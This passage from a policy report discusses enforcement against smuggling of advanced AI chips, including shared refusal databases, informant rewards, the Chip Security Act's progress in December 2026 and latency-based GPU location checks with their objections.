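A shared database of refusals would warn distributors about buyers that other distributors had turned down. Banks in the United States have a similar arrangement, in which the law protects them from liability when they share suspicions of money laundering with each other.

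One refusal is weak evidence that a customer is a front. Suppose 10,000 customers include ten fronts, and each distributor refuses 60% of fronts and 3% of honest customers. After every customer has approached one distributor, the database of refusals contains six fronts and about 300 honest customers, so only 2% of the names are fronts. If every customer then approaches a second distributor that judges independently, about 3.6 fronts and nine honest customers will have two refusals, so 29% of the customers refused twice are fronts. This increase depends on the two judgments being independent, so the second distributor should not see the first refusal until it has made its own checks. Otherwise, it may copy the decision.

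Distributors compete with each other, so sharing customer names could raise antitrust problems, and an honest start-up could lose access to hardware because one distributor's employee misread a company register. BIS could run the database and answer only specific queries, and companies could have a right to see and correct their entries. A shared record of refusals might have helped after the Georgia orders failed, if the accused had tried a seller that had never heard of them.

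Nvidia may already be building a private database of this kind. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a report in The Information that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. With lists from many neoclouds, Nvidia could notice a customer that rents 700 H200s from each of five operators, which no single operator could see. But Nvidia also learns a great deal about the neoclouds' business from these lists, and the neoclouds can hardly refuse to provide them while chips are scarce.

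Requiring statements for large domestic sales would help against front buyers in the United States. If Hao Global's supplier had needed to know where $60 million worth of GPUs would run, Hao Global would have had to name a real data center or invent one. BIS could also check an address in Texas without a foreign government's permission, so these visits would be easier than those abroad. Earthmade would have been harder to catch, since it allegedly already gave manufacturers false documents.

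Informants can report things that no seller's file contains. In the Super Micro case, someone had to supply thousands of replicas, repack the real servers and drive them away. The Singapore fraud case began with an anonymous tip. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, proposed giving informants 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects with their help. A civil penalty can reach twice the value of the sale, so an informant who reported Earthmade's $7.6 million order could in theory have received about $1.5 million to $4.6 million.

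A reward of that size may also attract false tips from competitors and angry former employees. The bill would pay only when a tip leads to a fine, which removes most of the reason to invent a tip, though investigators would still have to read them all. Companies may also object that their staff would go straight to the government instead of telling the compliance department, but that is the sensible choice for an employee whose boss is part of the scheme.

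### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment.

The sponsors then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed it among three chip bills expected to join the Senate's version. In August, conservative groups urged House leaders to keep all three, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026). Another conservative, Tiahrt (2026), disagreed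 in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, calling for a defense bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three bills to the final defense package. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), reported that this was the first time Scott had signaled support for them. According to Faisal, House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's was the last approval needed. Congress still has to vote on the package and the president has to sign it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gives at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks President Trump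 would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill.

The bill would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that go abroad. The name suggests a device inside the chip, but the definition is much wider. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) lists four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certifications by a US company that it still has and controls its chips
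- location checks in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce chooses.

Rehman notes that under the March 2026 text any one of these would be enough, and the Commerce Department decides which. That choice matters more than anything else in the bill, because if the department chose periodic audits, a buyer like Super Micro's could prepare for them, as that buyer allegedly did for the audit and the inspection in 2025. Rehman wants at least some inspections to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections.

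The deadlines are also long. The table applies the March text to a law enacted in December 2026. The final text may differ.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism | 1 year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Require reports when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be | 1 year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 2 years after enactment | December 2028 |
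| Require stronger mechanisms, if the Secretary wants to | 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The original bill required the basic mechanism within 180 days. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. An August 2025 amendment on the House Rules Committee website already allowed a year.

### How a chip can prove where it is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted server at a known place sends the GPU a random number to sign, as in the inspector's cryptographic test, and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

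maximum distance in kilometers = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the GPU's answer after 6 milliseconds, the GPU is at most 600 kilometers away. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the GPU look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner.

The method identifies a machine's country more reliably than its building. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond. The check could distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not always Singapore from Johor Bahru, just across the water. An inspector would still need to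 visit to establish which company has the machine.

In the Super Micro case, regular checks of this kind would probably have shown the company within weeks that something was wrong, without a warehouse visit. The 2,107 servers that the auditors counted should have contained about 17,000 GPUs, and replicas could not have produced a response from any of them.

The four American companies are a harder case for the law, because the March text covers chips exported or transferred abroad, and their suppliers sold the GPUs inside the United States. The law would help only if manufacturers put the same software on every chip and kept it on after a domestic sale. The 400 A100s in the Janford case may also be too old to support it, since Nvidia introduced this kind of cryptographic check with later chips.

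### Silent chips and other objections

A smuggled GPU will usually stop sending its location rather than send one in Shenzhen, but some GPUs that were never diverted also go silent. Suppose smugglers have diverted 500 of 100,000 GPUs, all 500 are silent, and 1% of the rest are silent in any week. Only a third of the roughly 1,500 silent GPUs have been diverted. If only 0.1% of the rest stay silent for a month, five out of six GPUs that have been silent that long are diverted. The bill leaves room for waiting by telling the Commerce Department to allow reasonable time for repairs before a report is due.

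In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing.

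Nvidia has since weakened the objection by requiring foreign neoclouds to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which estimates location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Bloomberg described the plan as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026). But Nvidia has given no start date, and although the software works for customers who want to cooperate, it has not yet been tried on many who don't.

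Distributors worry more about delay. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, said that customers who had passed proper checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He meant mainly the November license rule, which he feared could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he would gladly promise to install the free software if it helped his customers get approval. A location check could therefore save honest buyers time, provided BIS approves them faster in return.

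Privacy is a stronger objection to some designs than to others. A timed answer needs only the chip's identity, a signature and the time. Software that also collects data on performance and workload can reveal how busy a data center is, which its customers may not want Nvidia or the US government to know. The law could require timed answers without requiring chips to report performance and workload.

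Foreign buyers may also fear that software able to locate a chip could later disable it. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers could exploit them and customers would lose trust in American technology. A timed signature doesn't require any ability to shut down the chip, so this argument is weak against the Chip Security Act's location checks. It is much stronger against the bill Foster plans for next year, which would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and would have the license verified before the chip could connect. Such a license could stop a smuggled server from working in any data center that needed a connection, but an error in the license database could also stop a hospital's server from working.
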